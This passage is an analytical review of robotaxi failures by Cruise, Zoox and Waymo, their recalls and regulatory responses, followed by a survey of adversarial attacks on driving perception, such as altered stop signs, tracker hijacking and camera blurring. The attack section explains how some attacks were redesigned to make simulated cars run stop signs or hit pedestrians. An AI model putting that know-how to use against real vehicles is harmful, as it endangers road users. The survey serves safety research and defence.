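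Even then, the taxi took another three seconds to stop. Exponent says the malfunction triggered an "immediate stop", but Koopman points out that Cruise's definition of this state calls for slowing gradually.

The wheel spin came too late to prevent the taxi's second movement, but responding to it could have ended that movement sooner. The other signs were available before the taxi started moving again, but the public timeline shows no step at which the software checked the impact label against them. The taxi also moved before receiving an answer to its request for remote assistance.

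### A fallback that requires driving

The taxi was trying to reach a minimal risk condition. *Minimal risk condition*, a definition from the British standards body BSI, describes this as a stable, stopped state that a vehicle reaches after a fallback manoeuvre to reduce the risk of a collision or other loss. Despite the name, the state need not have the lowest possible risk. Koopman notes that SAE J3016, the industry document that defines the term, excludes safety from its scope.

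The best way to stop depends on what has gone wrong. In BSI's examples, a car on a highway with a minor sensor fault might pull onto the hard shoulder, while a slow urban shuttle with a damaged forward lidar might halt immediately. The software must therefore diagnose the problem correctly to choose how to stop. This is difficult after a collision because the person struck may be under the vehicle or too close for the sensors to see, and the impact may have damaged the sensors. If the fallback involves more driving, it relies on the same perception software that has just failed.

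The two possible mistakes also have very different consequences. A taxi that moves when it should not can drag someone, whereas one that stays put unnecessarily blocks a lane, which can delay an ambulance or lead to a rear-end collision. San Francisco's emergency services had complained dozens of times about robotaxis blocking roads and disrupting emergency scenes, and Koopman suggests that this criticism may have influenced Cruise's rule. The published reports do not confirm this. The only reason they give is that Cruise wanted the vehicle to move away from active traffic.

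Koopman proposes that a vehicle should not move after a collision until the position of every vulnerable road user is unambiguous, including anyone who may be underneath it. This is a sensible aim, but software that has located a person wrongly with high confidence may treat the condition as met. Koopman's other proposal, waiting for a remote operator to confirm that it is safe to move, is more robust to that error. Cruise's software could have applied such a rule without knowing which side of the taxi was hit. It had already assumed, correctly, that the object might be a person, but it still allowed the taxi to move.

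### Harm without a component fault

Exponent found no hardware failure or software fault that could have contributed to the crash. Harm that occurs without such a fault is the subject of the international standard ISO 21448, *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2022). It sets out how to avoid unreasonable risk from "functional insufficiencies", which can be gaps in the specification of what the vehicle should do or limits in how well its electronic systems perform. Faults such as a broken sensor fall under a separate series, ISO 26262, and ISO 21448 also excludes cyberattacks.

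Both kinds of insufficiency appear in the Cruise crash. The lidar-based tracking performed poorly on a person lying close to the bumper. The specification allowed the vehicle to drive away on its own after hitting a presumed person if the impact seemed to be at the side. Replacing parts or looking for code that departs from its specification would not have solved either problem. Koopman argues that a hazard analysis should identify such situations before they occur on public roads, but says the published material does not show whether Cruise had identified this one.

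### Two accounts of the cause

Exponent names the wrong impact label as the root cause of the vehicle's second movement. Koopman puts more weight on the decision to let the vehicle move at all after a collision that might have involved a pedestrian. The two explanations are compatible, but Exponent's suggests classifying impacts more accurately, while Koopman's suggests limiting the effects of a wrong label. Koopman's is more useful for design because no classifier will be right about every collision.

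They differ more sharply over the first impact. Cruise said in its summary of the findings that the taxi "unavoidably" struck the pedestrian. Koopman objects that the taxi had accelerated from 5.5 to 13.5 mph while she was crossing its lane, because a machine-learned model predicted that she would be out of the lane by the time it arrived. The prediction was correct, but California law requires drivers to slow down for a pedestrian in a crosswalk. A slower taxi would also have had more time to react when she came back into its lane.

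Exponent calculated that the taxi could have avoided her only by commanding the brakes at least 0.78 seconds before impact. She landed in its lane just 0.78 seconds before impact, so the taxi would have had to react instantly, which no real system can do. Exponent also says the collision might have been unavoidable even if the software had reacted to the Nissan hitting her.

That is hard to reconcile with its own figures. The recorded speeds put the taxi about 23 metres from the point where it later hit her when the Nissan struck her. Exponent's calculation implies that the taxi needed about 6.5 metres to stop from 18.4 mph, including the delay in the brakes. If it had started braking one second after the Nissan's impact, it would have stopped with roughly 9 metres to spare. The taxi had ample distance to brake, so the difficulty was in recognising what had happened in the next lane.

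A human driver would probably have hit the pedestrian too. Exponent estimates that people take two to three seconds to respond to an unexpected hazard at night, and braking would have taken another second or so. But it concludes that an attentive driver would have noticed the impact and investigated before driving on. Koopman criticises the analysis for changing its standard, sometimes expecting no more of the taxi than of a human and sometimes excusing errors that a human would not make.

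Koopman worked from the same redacted document and had no independent access to the vehicle's data, so this criticism is strongest where it relies on facts that Exponent accepts. They disagree, for example, about the pedestrian's position at impact. Exponent says she had landed face down in the lane, whereas Koopman says she was at least partly on the taxi's hood. Koopman's version relies on notes of a remote operator's recollection, which Quinn Emanuel could not verify.

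### The recall

Cruise did not mention the dragging when it briefed state and federal regulators the next day. California suspended the company's driverless permits on October 24. Quinn Emanuel found no proof of intentional deception but blamed poor leadership. Welch (2024) reports in *GM admits to 'numerous' failings in Cruise robotaxi debacle* that the chief executive resigned and the company cut almost a quarter of its workforce.

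In November 2023 Cruise recalled the software in all 950 of its driverless systems (recall 23E-086). Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023) locates the defect in the collision detection system, which could order a vehicle to pull over when it should have stayed where it was after a collision with a pedestrian low on the ground in its path. The company estimated that a collision with a risk of serious injury could recur once every 10 million to 100 million miles. Its vehicles had driven a little over five million miles before the San Francisco crash. That early crash is a reason to be cautious about the upper end of the estimate, though one event does not disprove it.

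The remedy was a software update to the collision detection system. Cruise said the update would have kept the taxi stationary on October 2, but did not describe the changes. The recall covered only what the vehicle did after a collision, so it is not evidence that Cruise had fixed the loss of tracking or the failure to foresee the Nissan's collision.

The US road-safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), had opened a wider investigation into whether Cruise vehicles were careful enough around pedestrians. NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2025) lists five collisions with pedestrians, three of which caused injuries, and says that the vehicle took evasive action each time. The agency closed the investigation in January 2025, citing the recall and the end of Cruise's operations.

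Another robotaxi company later had a similar problem without any misclassified impact. In May 2025 an e-scooter rider hit a stationary Zoox robotaxi in San Francisco and fell beside it. The robotaxi then started to move but did not touch the rider. Zoox's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E037* (2025), which covers 270 vehicles, says that a vehicle setting off from a stop could fail to keep detecting a person lying right next to it. Zoox's separate system for detecting impacts and alerting remote staff did not stop the robotaxi from starting to move. The company paused its driverless service and updated the software within two weeks.

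## Waymo, 2025–2026: stopped school buses and closed freeway lanes

On the morning of January 12, 2026, a school bus stopped on East Oltorf Street in Austin, Texas, to pick up children. Its red lights were flashing, and its two stop arms, the hinged stop signs on the driver's side, were out. An empty robotaxi from Waymo, Alphabet's self-driving unit, was coming the other way and stopped for the bus. The robotaxi's software sent a remote worker the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The worker answered "No", and the robotaxi drove past the bus while the stop arms were still out.

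There was no crash. According to the NTSB's preliminary account, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), the robotaxi was the first vehicle to stop. Five human drivers also passed the bus: three after the robotaxi stopped, a fourth just before the worker replied, and a fifth behind the robotaxi. Shepardson (2026) reported in *NTSB says Waymo robotaxis illegally passed stopped school buses in new incidents* that the passing cars prompted the question, but the NTSB gives only the order of events.

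### The worker's answer as a label

In remote assistance, a person elsewhere gives information or advice to a driverless vehicle. In this case, a person in Novi, Michigan, acted as the classifier and gave a false negative. The planner apparently used that answer as it would have used a label from the vehicle's own software.

The question combined two others: whether the vehicle ahead was a school bus and whether its signals were on. The software received the same answer, "no", whether the worker saw another kind of vehicle, saw a school bus with its lights off, or could not make out the lights and guessed. The NTSB has not published what images the worker saw or whether the interface allowed an answer such as "not sure".

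A second opinion helps most when it is wrong in different cases from the first. Suppose the software alone would wrongly drive past one stopped bus in 100, and a remote worker would wrongly answer "No" for one in 50. If the vehicle moves only when both agree, and their errors are independent, it passes one bus in 5,000. If the worker is wrong about a quarter of the buses that the software gets wrong, it passes one in 400. If the worker's answer replaces the software's, it passes one in 50, twice as many as with the software alone.

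Waymo's rule for combining the robotaxi's own assessment with the worker's reply is not public. But the robotaxi had correctly stopped and moved only after the worker replied, so the reply seems to have undone a correct response in this case.

For the worker's check to be independent of the software, it would have had to use different evidence. If the worker saw only the robotaxi's camera images, a poor angle or low sun could have misled both the worker and the software. In *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, Koopman suggests that Waymo could avoid school buses by using online tracking software that gives their positions. The same data could also help check the label, since a bus's reported position doesn't depend on camera images, although it wouldn't show whether the stop arms were out.

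The worker may also have seen other cars drive past the bus. Four had passed by the time the worker replied, and an onlooker could easily take that as a sign that the bus was not loading. Nobody has established whether the passing cars influenced this worker. A second worker watching the same video would have been exposed to the same cue.

A safer rule would let the remote worker keep a vehicle stopped but not release it on their judgment alone. The robotaxi could have waited until its own cameras also stopped detecting an extended stop arm or flashing lights. It would sometimes wait needlessly because the software had mistaken another vehicle for a loading bus, but that delay is usually minor compared with the danger of driving past children.

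After the Cruise crash, Koopman proposed that a vehicle should wait for a remote operator's confirmation before moving. In Austin, the Waymo vehicle waited, but the remote operator's confirmation was wrong. An analyst who reviews a security alert using only the product's own summary is in a similar position to that operator.

Less than six weeks before the Austin incident, federal regulators at NHTSA asked Waymo what criteria its software or remote assistance could use to let a vehicle proceed past a stopped school bus. In the same document, *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025), they also asked how Waymo designs changes to the remote assistance interface.

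### The recall of December 2025

A video from Atlanta first drew NHTSA's attention. NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025) describes how, on September 22, 2025, a robotaxi came out of a side street, stopped at a school bus, and then steered around the front of it. It passed close to students who were getting off, then passed the stop arm on the other side. Waymo's vehicles were driving about two million miles a week, and NHTSA thought similar incidents had probably occurred.

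Waymo gave its explanation in *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which it filed with NHTSA. Its vehicles had slowed or stopped for school buses and then set off again too early. The software has a feature that keeps robotaxis from holding up priority vehicles, including public and school buses. A software release dated August 20, 2025 changed how the system predicted other road users' intentions. With the new predictions, the software sometimes determined that the robotaxi was in a school bus's way and moved the robotaxi to clear the road.

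On this account, the software recognised the school bus well enough to yield to it but wrongly predicted what the bus was about to do, and the priority rule then caused the vehicle to move. Sculley and colleagues warned that a change to one model can alter what a downstream component does. This is a clear example, because the same rule had been in the software earlier without causing the problem.

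The remedy changed how the software selects an action, so that staying stopped for a school bus with flashing lights or an extended stop arm now takes priority over getting out of another vehicle's way. This is a sound repair because it should work even when the prediction is wrong. Waymo installed it between November 5 and 17, along with other changes to behaviour around school buses, so the recall of 3,067 vehicles it filed on December 10 required no further work. Waymo knew of 12 traffic citations for the earlier behaviour and no collisions.

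### The incidents after the update

The passings continued, and by early December Austin's school district had documented 19 of them. *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (Claims Journal, 2026) describes one in which a robotaxi stopped briefly and then proceeded while a student was crossing the street. The district said that five of the 19 took place in November after a software update. Education Week (2026) reported that the district's count had reached 23 by the time the NTSB opened its investigation on January 23, 2026.

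On November 6, 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query, which examines whether a recall fixed the defect. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026) quotes the agency's finding that "a majority" of the incidents it had identified happened after November 17, 2025, the day Waymo finished the update. The agency keeps the total confidential, so the exact size of the majority is unknown. Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and received no citations since March.

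Koopman counts two failed fixes and asks how anyone outside the company can know whether the next one has worked. The question is fair, but the later incidents may not all have the same cause as the earlier ones. On January 12, the robotaxi waited at the bus, then moved after a person gave it a wrong answer. Even a perfect fix to the priority rule would not have prevented that. The causes of the other later incidents are not public, and NHTSA is trying to find them as part of its query. The NTSB's investigation was also still open in November 2026, and the agency had not determined a probable cause. Koopman expected the final report to take 12 to 24 months.

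### Closed freeway lanes

In April 2026, Waymo robotaxis in Phoenix drove past freeway ramp closure signs that their software did not recognise and entered planned construction zones. Waymo listed six such events, five of them on one day, in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026). It restricted freeway driving until it had improved how the vehicles identified closures and responded to them.

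On May 18, seven robotaxis in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes with active construction. Waymo wrote that the software had put too much weight on avoiding other freeway hazards "and/or" had failed to recognise the construction zone. In the first case, the vehicle could have correctly identified the closed lane and entered it anyway to avoid another hazard. Waymo did not say how many of the seven entries had each cause.

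Waymo stopped driverless freeway trips again the next day, and in June it recalled 3,871 vehicles. The update addressed both possible causes by improving recognition of construction zones and giving them higher priority over other hazards. It also made vehicles slow down when they detect that they may be in a construction zone. This is a sensible response to an uncertain classification, since slowing down does little harm if the classifier is wrong. Waymo also made more remote assistance available to vehicles that enter a zone. It began resuming freeway trips on June 25.

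In the autumn, the vehicles entered closed lanes again. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports eight entries between October 1 and November 6, and three more on November 9. *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles* (Wilkins, 2026) reports that Waymo updated its software on November 6 to "reduce exposure to closed freeway lanes", so the last three entries came after another fix.

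Two incidents received most of the public attention. On November 5, three robotaxis drove into an active closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame. The next day, on Interstate 280 in San Francisco, another tried to pass California Highway Patrol cars that were running a traffic break, a rolling roadblock that slows the traffic behind it. The robotaxi briefly drove onto the shoulder before an officer blocked it. It is not publicly known whether the software failed to recognise the roadblock or recognised it and still directed the car to pass.

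California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless vehicles from the state's freeways on November 11, calling their operation there an "imminent hazard to public safety". *DMV Bans Waymo from California Freeways* (2026) reports that the restriction applies to both of the company's permits, for commercial service and driverless testing. Waymo then stopped driverless freeway trips in its other markets too. It called the episodes "largely isolated incidents", according to Potter in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*, but two recalls for much the same behaviour within six months make that description doubtful.

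### The two November recalls

On November 19 Waymo filed two recalls. One, numbered 26E-086, concerns the closed lanes. According to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026), Waymo said that in unusual circumstances a vehicle may enter a closed freeway lane and keep driving in it. Waymo reported no collisions or injuries and was still working on a remedy. Wilkins quotes a fuller phrase, "improperly recognizing and failing to avoid" closed lanes, and credits it to the California regulator but links to the recall filing, so its source is unclear. The phrase covers both recognition and action without identifying which failed each time a vehicle entered a closed lane.

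The other recall concerns intersections where police or other emergency workers direct traffic by hand. It followed a collision in which a robotaxi obeyed an officer's directions until something temporarily blocked its view of the officer. The software may have lost track of the officer, much as Uber's software in Tempe discarded a pedestrian's history, or it may have kept the track but treated the instruction as having ended. The published accounts do not establish which happened. In either case, the software needs to retain an order to stay stopped when a truck passes in front of the officer, because the order is still in force. Waymo completed an update on November 6.

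Detection and response are easier to separate in another 2026 recall. Waymo wrote in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) that on faster roads a vehicle might slow but not stop after detecting a flooded lane that it might be unable to cross. Because the software had already detected the hazard, a more accurate flood detector would not by itself have corrected its weak response.

Reports of these cases give different vehicle counts, mostly because they cover different groups of vehicles at different times.

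| Date | Document | Vehicles | Group covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | First NHTSA school-bus investigation | about 2,000 | Fifth-generation system; NHTSA's estimate |
| December 2025 | Recall 25E-084 (school buses) | 3,067 | Fifth-generation driverless vehicles with the affected software |
| June 2026 | Recall 26E-035 (construction zones) | 3,871 | Fifth-generation vehicles capable of driverless freeway trips |
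| November 2026 | NHTSA recall query (school buses) | 2,895 | Vehicles under review for the 2025 remedy |
| November 2026 | Recall 26E-086 (closed lanes) | 4,488 | Fifth- and sixth-generation systems |

The Machine Record's *Waymo filed two NHTSA software recalls covering its robotaxis* cites a report that put the November recalls at 3,871 vehicles. This is exactly the June figure, so somebody probably copied it from the earlier filing. Rivers's figure of 4,488 fits better because the November recall added the sixth-generation vehicles. The gap between 3,067 and 2,895 has no published explanation.

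### Waymo's overall safety record

Waymo says its vehicles have 95% fewer serious crashes than human drivers and 82% fewer crashes that cause injuries. In December 2025, it also claimed twelve times fewer injury crashes involving pedestrians, according to Bloomberg's *Waymo Plans Software Recall to Address Bus Incidents* (2025). If the company's figures are roughly right, these reductions affect the total number of injuries much more than the incidents described here, none of which is known to have injured anyone.

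They are weak evidence, however, of how a robotaxi behaves at a stopped school bus. The 12 citations in the December recall fell within about seven weeks. At two million miles a week, that is one citation per 1.2 million miles, but very few of those miles can have included a stopped school bus. The more useful rate is passings per stopped bus encountered. In its December 2025 letter, NHTSA asked Waymo for the number of encounters.

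Koopman roughly estimates that Waymo's vehicles were perhaps ten times worse than human drivers at obeying school-bus rules, while the company maintained that they were better. Outsiders cannot check either claim without the number of encounters. Koopman also argues that if the behaviour was new in autumn 2025, millions of safe miles on earlier software were a poor guide to it. Waymo's recall report supports the premise that the behaviour was new, since it dates it to the August release.

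### Restricting where the vehicles drive

At the end of November 2026, the only remedy in force for the closed-lane defect was to keep driverless vehicles off freeways. An automated driving system's operational design domain is the set of conditions in which it is designed to work, which can include places, times of day and weather. Narrowing the domain keeps the vehicle away from inputs that its software gets wrong, so it limits the harm even when nobody knows the cause of the errors. Waymo similarly added weather-related limits and updated its maps to deal with flooding while it developed a permanent remedy.

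Deciding when to lift the restriction is the weak point. Waymo resumed freeway trips after its April measures, and seven vehicles entered closed lanes in May. It resumed freeway trips again in late June, and the closed-lane entries listed in the November recall begin on October 1, more than three months later. Before lifting its ban, California's regulator now wants proof that the vehicles can reliably detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other hazards.

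Demonstrating that kind of reliability takes many encounters. If a vehicle wrongly enters one closure in 1,000, it has about a 5% chance (0.999^3,000) of handling 3,000 closures without an error. A company would therefore need about 3,000 independent encounters without an entry to be 95% confident that the true rate is below one in 1,000. Encounters by several robotaxis with the same cones on the same night are not independent, because the vehicles run the same software and are likely to make the same mistake. The actual entries came in clusters of five, seven and three in a day. Waymo can still collect encounters during the ban because it continues to test on freeways with trained specialists behind the wheel.

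A restriction also needs a boundary that the vehicle can identify more reliably than the hazard. Freeways work well because they are on the map. But trips that avoid them use streets with more junctions and pedestrians, so the ban may add back some of the risk it removes.

School buses run on a timetable, even though they have no fixed location. The Austin and Atlanta districts asked Waymo not to offer rides during pickup and drop-off hours. Waymo refused Austin's request, and Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reported that the company considered its software fixes sufficient. Accounts of Austin's request differ. Shepardson describes it as a halt only around schools, which might not have kept the robotaxi off East Oltorf Street at 7:55 a.m. on January 12. A halt to all rides during those hours would have kept it off the street. Koopman says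 Waymo could instead have put safety drivers in the vehicles.

A boundary like this hardly exists for officers directing traffic, who may appear at any intersection after a crash or a power cut. A robotaxi that still serves the city has to interpret their signals.

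## Attacks on driving perception: which ones change how the car moves

The errors in Tempe, San Francisco and Austin were accidental, but people can also mislead a car's perception on purpose, for example by putting stickers on a stop sign so that a classifier fails to recognise it. Many researchers have shown that such attacks change the label, but far fewer have checked whether the car then moves differently. Those who checked found that hiding a sign in most camera frames can have no effect, because the car may need to detect the sign only briefly.

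### Early attacks on traffic signs

Sitawarin, Bhagoji and colleagues (2018), in *DARTS*, altered traffic signs so that a classifier mistook them for other signs the researchers had chosen. They also altered company logos and made-up signs so that the classifier labelled them, with high scores, as real traffic signs. They drove past printed versions with a camera on the vehicle and ran the video through their own recognition software. The attacks produced a wrong label more than 90% of the time, but the software did not control the vehicle.

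*Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) extended this method and reported the first successful physical attack on a commercial car's sign recognition. The altered signs consistently fooled the system in real driving conditions. This result also covers only what the car recognised, not whether it changed speed.

### Hiding an object or moving its track

Jia, Lu and colleagues (2019), in *Fooling Detection Alone is Not Enough*, attacked a tracker that used the settings earlier work had recommended for video at 30 frames per second. The tracker started following an object after six detections and dropped it after 60 consecutive misses, or two seconds.

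An attack that only hides the object must therefore succeed in 60 consecutive frames, or two seconds. Jia and colleagues put the required success rate at over 98% of frames, and even that is not reliable. If each frame is independent, an attack that works on 98% of frames has only a 30% chance (0.98^60) of hiding the object for a given run of 60. At 70%, about the best that researchers had achieved in road tests, the chance is less than one in a billion. Real misses tend to cluster, so long runs are more likely than this, but hiding an object for that long with a sticker is still difficult.

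A brief manipulation can have a longer effect if it gives the tracker the wrong velocity for an object. The tracker uses velocity to predict the object's position in the next frame, then looks for a detection that overlaps the prediction. In the attack by Jia and colleagues, the detector misses the real car and reports a similar one slightly to the side. The tracker treats this as the same car and calculates that it is moving sideways. When the attack stops, the track may have moved too far for the real car to match it. For up to two seconds, the software then follows a car that isn't there. It needs six more detections, or 0.2 seconds, to start tracking the real car again.

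Jia and colleagues tested an attack on 20 video clips. In half of them, it aimed to make a parked car seem to move into the road, and in the other half, to make a car ahead seem to move out of the way. It needed two to three frames on average. With three frames it succeeded almost every time, while an attack that only hid the car succeeded at most about 25% of the time.

The parked-car version looks more dangerous, because a phantom that lasts two seconds could trigger emergency braking. The car ahead goes missing for only 0.2 seconds, during which a vehicle at 65 mph travels about 6 metres. That gap may be too short to matter, although safety controllers tested with false lidar objects have crashed after gaps of more than 0.4 seconds. Jia and colleagues digitally altered recorded video and used no planner or vehicle, so they could not show what a car would do.

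### A hidden stop sign and a simulated car

In *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?*, Wang, Luo and colleagues (2023) tested whether attacks that hide stop signs from object detectors change how a car moves. They printed full-size signs altered by three published methods and filmed them at distances from 45 metres down to 4. They measured how often four object detectors found the sign in each distance band, then made a simulated car miss it at the same rates. The car had a tracker, a planner from Apollo (the open-source system that Piazzoni and colleagues used) and standard speed and steering controllers. They counted an attack as successful only if the car crossed the stop line.

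The attacks hid the stop sign from the detector 5% to 71% of the time in the camera frames, depending on the method and the detector. But none of them made the car run a stop sign in the simulator at 25 to 35 mph.

The attacks mostly worked at distances that did not matter for braking. At 30 mph the car needed about 15 metres to stop. One attack hid the sign well from far away, but between 15 and 20 metres the detector still found it in 90% of frames. The tracker was therefore already tracking the sign when the car had to start braking.

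The 71% figure also makes the attack look more effective than it was. It averages nine distance bands, and in the five beyond 20 metres that detector never found an unaltered sign either. Between 10 and 20 metres, it found the altered sign slightly more often than the unaltered one.

Wang and colleagues then redesigned the attacks for distances at which the detector can normally find the sign and the car still has room to stop. The table shows how often the car ran the sign in ten trials at each speed. It leaves out speeds at which the car sometimes ran an unaltered sign. YOLO is a widely used family of object detectors.

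| Detector | Speed (mph) | Original attack | Redesigned attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv2 | 25 | 0% | 100% |
| YOLOv3 | 25 | 0% | 40% |
| YOLOv3 | 30 | 0% | 100% |
| YOLOv5 | 25 | 0% | 10% |
| YOLOv5 | 30 | 0% | 80% |
| YOLOv5 | 35 | 0% | 100% |

On average, the share of frames in which the attacks hid the sign, which is the usual measure of their success, rose from 55% to 74%. The share of runs that ended in a violation rose much more, from zero to 72%.

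The zero results for the original attacks depend on hard braking of about 6 m/s², which stops a car from 35 mph in about 20 metres. At a gentler 3.4 m/s², the car needs 36 metres, so the tracker has to pick up the sign from further away, where the attacks work better. With this gentler braking, the original attack on YOLOv5 made the car run the sign in 20% of runs with Apollo's tracker settings and in 50% with those of Autoware, another open-source driving system.

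The simulation may also understate the danger. It randomized whether the car detected the sign in each frame, so it probably produced fewer long gaps in detection than a real detector would.

Hiding a person was easier. With an existing attack that used a printed T-shirt, the simulated car hit the pedestrian in 47% of runs, averaged over three detectors and three speeds. The redesigned version raised this to 82%. The results include no comparison with a pedestrian in ordinary clothes, so some of these collisions might have happened even without an attack.

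### Tests on commercial cars

Some of the same researchers then tried the stop-sign attacks on real cars, on the roof of a parking structure. In *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024) tested four 2023 and 2024 models from leading brands in the US. They do not say which car was which, but the four come from a list of five: the Tesla Model 3, Toyota Camry, Nissan Sentra, Mazda CX-30 and Hyundai Tucson.

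The researchers had no access to the cars' software. They designed each attack on their own detector and tested whether it also worked on the car. They counted an attack as successful if the car did not display a stop sign before passing it, or a speed limit sign when passing it.

Out of 30 combinations of car, sign, attack method and design model, 28 failed in all three attempts. The other two succeeded in all three, and both hid a stop sign from the same car. The overall success rate was 6.7%, compared with the average of 52% that the original papers reported for attacks on unfamiliar models. One of the three methods had previously fooled an unnamed commercial car, but it failed on all four cars in this test. The overall pattern is much firmer than the result for any single combination, because an attack that works 30% of the time would still fail three times in a row about a third of the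 time.

Wang and colleagues think one reason for the failures is that many cars store a sign after detecting it. They showed a sign to a stationary car for one to three seconds, hid it, waited up to a minute and drove past the spot. Three of the four cars behaved as if the sign were still there. These cars kept the sign in memory until they had passed its location, whereas a tracker drops an object after a fixed time.

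This kind of memory makes real signs harder to hide and fake signs easier to plant. Suppose a car has m separate chances to detect and store a sign, and an attack succeeds at each one with probability x. To hide a real sign, the attack has to succeed every time as the car approaches, which happens with probability x^m. To make the car store a fake sign, it has to succeed at least once, which happens with probability 1 − (1 − x)^m. With five chances and a success rate of 50% at each, hiding works about 3% of the time and faking works about 97% of the time. Hiding a sign can therefore be harder than evading a malware detector, because an altered file may have to pass only one scan.

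Wang and colleagues applied a version of this formula to hiding and faking attacks from the same earlier paper. Frame by frame, hiding a stop sign worked about three times as often as faking one. After allowing for the memory, they estimated success rates of 45% for hiding and 88% for faking. The formula assumes the chances are independent. If they are not, hiding is easier than estimated and faking is harder, but the direction of the effect is convincing. So a design that protects a car well against missed signs can also make one false detection last until the car has passed the spot.

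Memory cannot fully explain why the attacks failed on the real cars, though. The one car without memory resisted every attack, and the only car the attacks fooled had memory. The software in these cars may differ too much from the models the researchers used to design the attacks.

The low test speed probably also favoured the cars. At 5 mph, the rooftop speed limit, a car takes about 22 seconds to cover the last 50 metres before a sign. At 35 mph it takes about three seconds, which leaves far fewer chances to detect the sign. Wang and colleagues did not try fake signs on the four cars. They judged every result by the display, so their tests do not show whether any car would have braked.

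### Driving models without labels in between

A driving model trained end to end may have no "stop sign" label for an attacker to change. Its parts pass each other latent features, which are learned numbers with no fixed meaning to a human. Transfuser, for example, compresses camera images and lidar data into 512 numbers and uses them to predict the car's next positions, which a controller follows.

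An end-to-end model has no rule that ties one wrong label to one action, but its camera images are just as exposed to attack. Its errors are also harder to find, because engineers cannot check whether the model mistook a stop sign for something else. Many methods for detecting attacks rely on labels, scores or boxes drawn around objects, and an end-to-end model may not produce any of these.

Sahu, Hazra and colleagues (*AD²*, 2026) attacked Transfuser and a similar model, Interfuser, while the models drove a 1.1 km route through heavy traffic in simulation. The attacks affected only the cameras, not the lidar. One blurred the images, as sound waves can do by disturbing a camera's stabiliser. The others added ghost objects or the coloured strips that electromagnetic interference can cause.

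Each drive's score is the percentage of the route completed, multiplied by a penalty for each violation. The penalty is 0.6 for hitting another vehicle and 0.7 for running a red light, so a car that finishes the route but hits one vehicle, with no other violations, scores 60.

| Blurred frames | Transfuser's score | Interfuser's score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 74 |
| Every 11th | 36 | 70 |
| Every 4th | 18 | 26 |
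| All | 0.13 | 1.5 |

When every frame was blurred, Transfuser had 11 collisions and ran three red lights, and Interfuser got stuck after 9% of the route. Blurring only every 11th frame, or about two frames a second, still caused two collisions for Transfuser.

The other attacks gave erratic results. With medium interference, Transfuser scored 22 when the attack hit every 11th frame but a perfect 100 when it hit every 4th. Without any attack, Interfuser drove so cautiously that it ran out of time and scored 74, yet it scored 100 under three of the interference settings. The scores seem to come from one run per setting, on a single route in a simulator with some randomness, so one chance collision can lower a score by 40 points. The steady decline in scores under blur is better evidence than any individual score.

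Interfuser generally lost less than Transfuser, which Sahu and colleagues attribute to its safety controller, which limits the driving commands. This is plausible, but the two models also differ in other ways. Interfuser's controller also relies on a map of nearby objects predicted by the same neural network, so blurred images can cause errors in both the network and the controller. Because Sahu and colleagues did not test a conventional system on the same route, their results do not show that end-to-end driving is easier to attack.

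### Small vehicles and late commands

Tests on physical vehicles avoid some of the simplifications of a simulator. In *Experimental Evaluation of Security Attacks on Self-Driving Car Platforms*, Nguyen, Lee and Husain (2026) attacked small camera-only vehicles that drive at one to two metres per second. A neural network picks a point on the road ahead, and the vehicle steers towards it. Each 13-second run had five seconds of normal driving and eight seconds under attack, and they repeated each attack ten times.

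| Attack | Average steering deviation | Change in frame rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.02 | – |
| Dropping camera frames | 0.08 | −75% |
| Projecting false lane lines onto the track | 0.27 | +4% |
| Altering each image in repeated small steps | 0.42 | −69% |
| Overwriting the network's output | 0.72 | about 0 |

Overwriting the output bypasses perception. It caused the largest average deviation, but the effect varied so much that the average is only a rough guide. The stepwise image attack slowed the vehicle's software because the vehicle's own computer calculated the alterations. The slowdown would not occur if the attacker calculated them elsewhere. All these attacks except the projected lines require the attacker to already have access to the vehicle's software or network.

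Nguyen and colleagues measured steering commands rather than the vehicle's path, and they acknowledge that they did not record lane departures or collisions. This limitation matters for dropped frames, which changed steering little, because a command that was correct for the vehicle's position a moment ago can be wrong by the time it takes effect.

The effect of late commands on driving is clearer in a test of cloud-assisted driving, in which a remote server does the perception and sends commands back to the car. In *Adversarial Robustness Analysis of Cloud-Assisted Autonomous Driving Systems*, Al Islam and El-Wakeel (2026) drove a small robot car around a track with three stop signs. The images and labels in these runs were unaltered. The car stopped at all three signs with a network delay of 100 milliseconds but missed them all at 150 milliseconds. When the network lost 2% of the data packets,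 the car missed two signs. At the highest levels of delay and loss, it left its lane and failed to complete laps.

Al Islam and El-Wakeel also attacked the server's object detector. The strongest attack cut its recall from 0.68 to 0.15 and its precision, the share of its detections that are correct, from 0.73 to 0.22. They conclude that perception errors and network delay make each other worse. That seems likely, but they tested the detector on a set of images and the driving under only network problems, and they report no drive that combined the two. They also describe the results for the mildest packet loss inconsistently. In the text, the car stopped at every sign, but in the table it missed the third.

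### From test tracks to roads

Small vehicles are a poor guide to the timing of an attack on a full-size car. With braking of 6 m/s², a vehicle moving at 2 m/s stops in about 33 centimetres, whereas a car at 35 mph needs about 20 metres. The small vehicle can detect a sign very late and still stop, so testing it doesn't cover the range of distances that decided the stop-sign results. Small vehicles may also overstate an attack's effect. Those that Nguyen and colleagues used had one camera and acted on each image as it arrived, whereas a road car with several sensors and a tracker may filter out a disturbance that sends a small vehicle off course.

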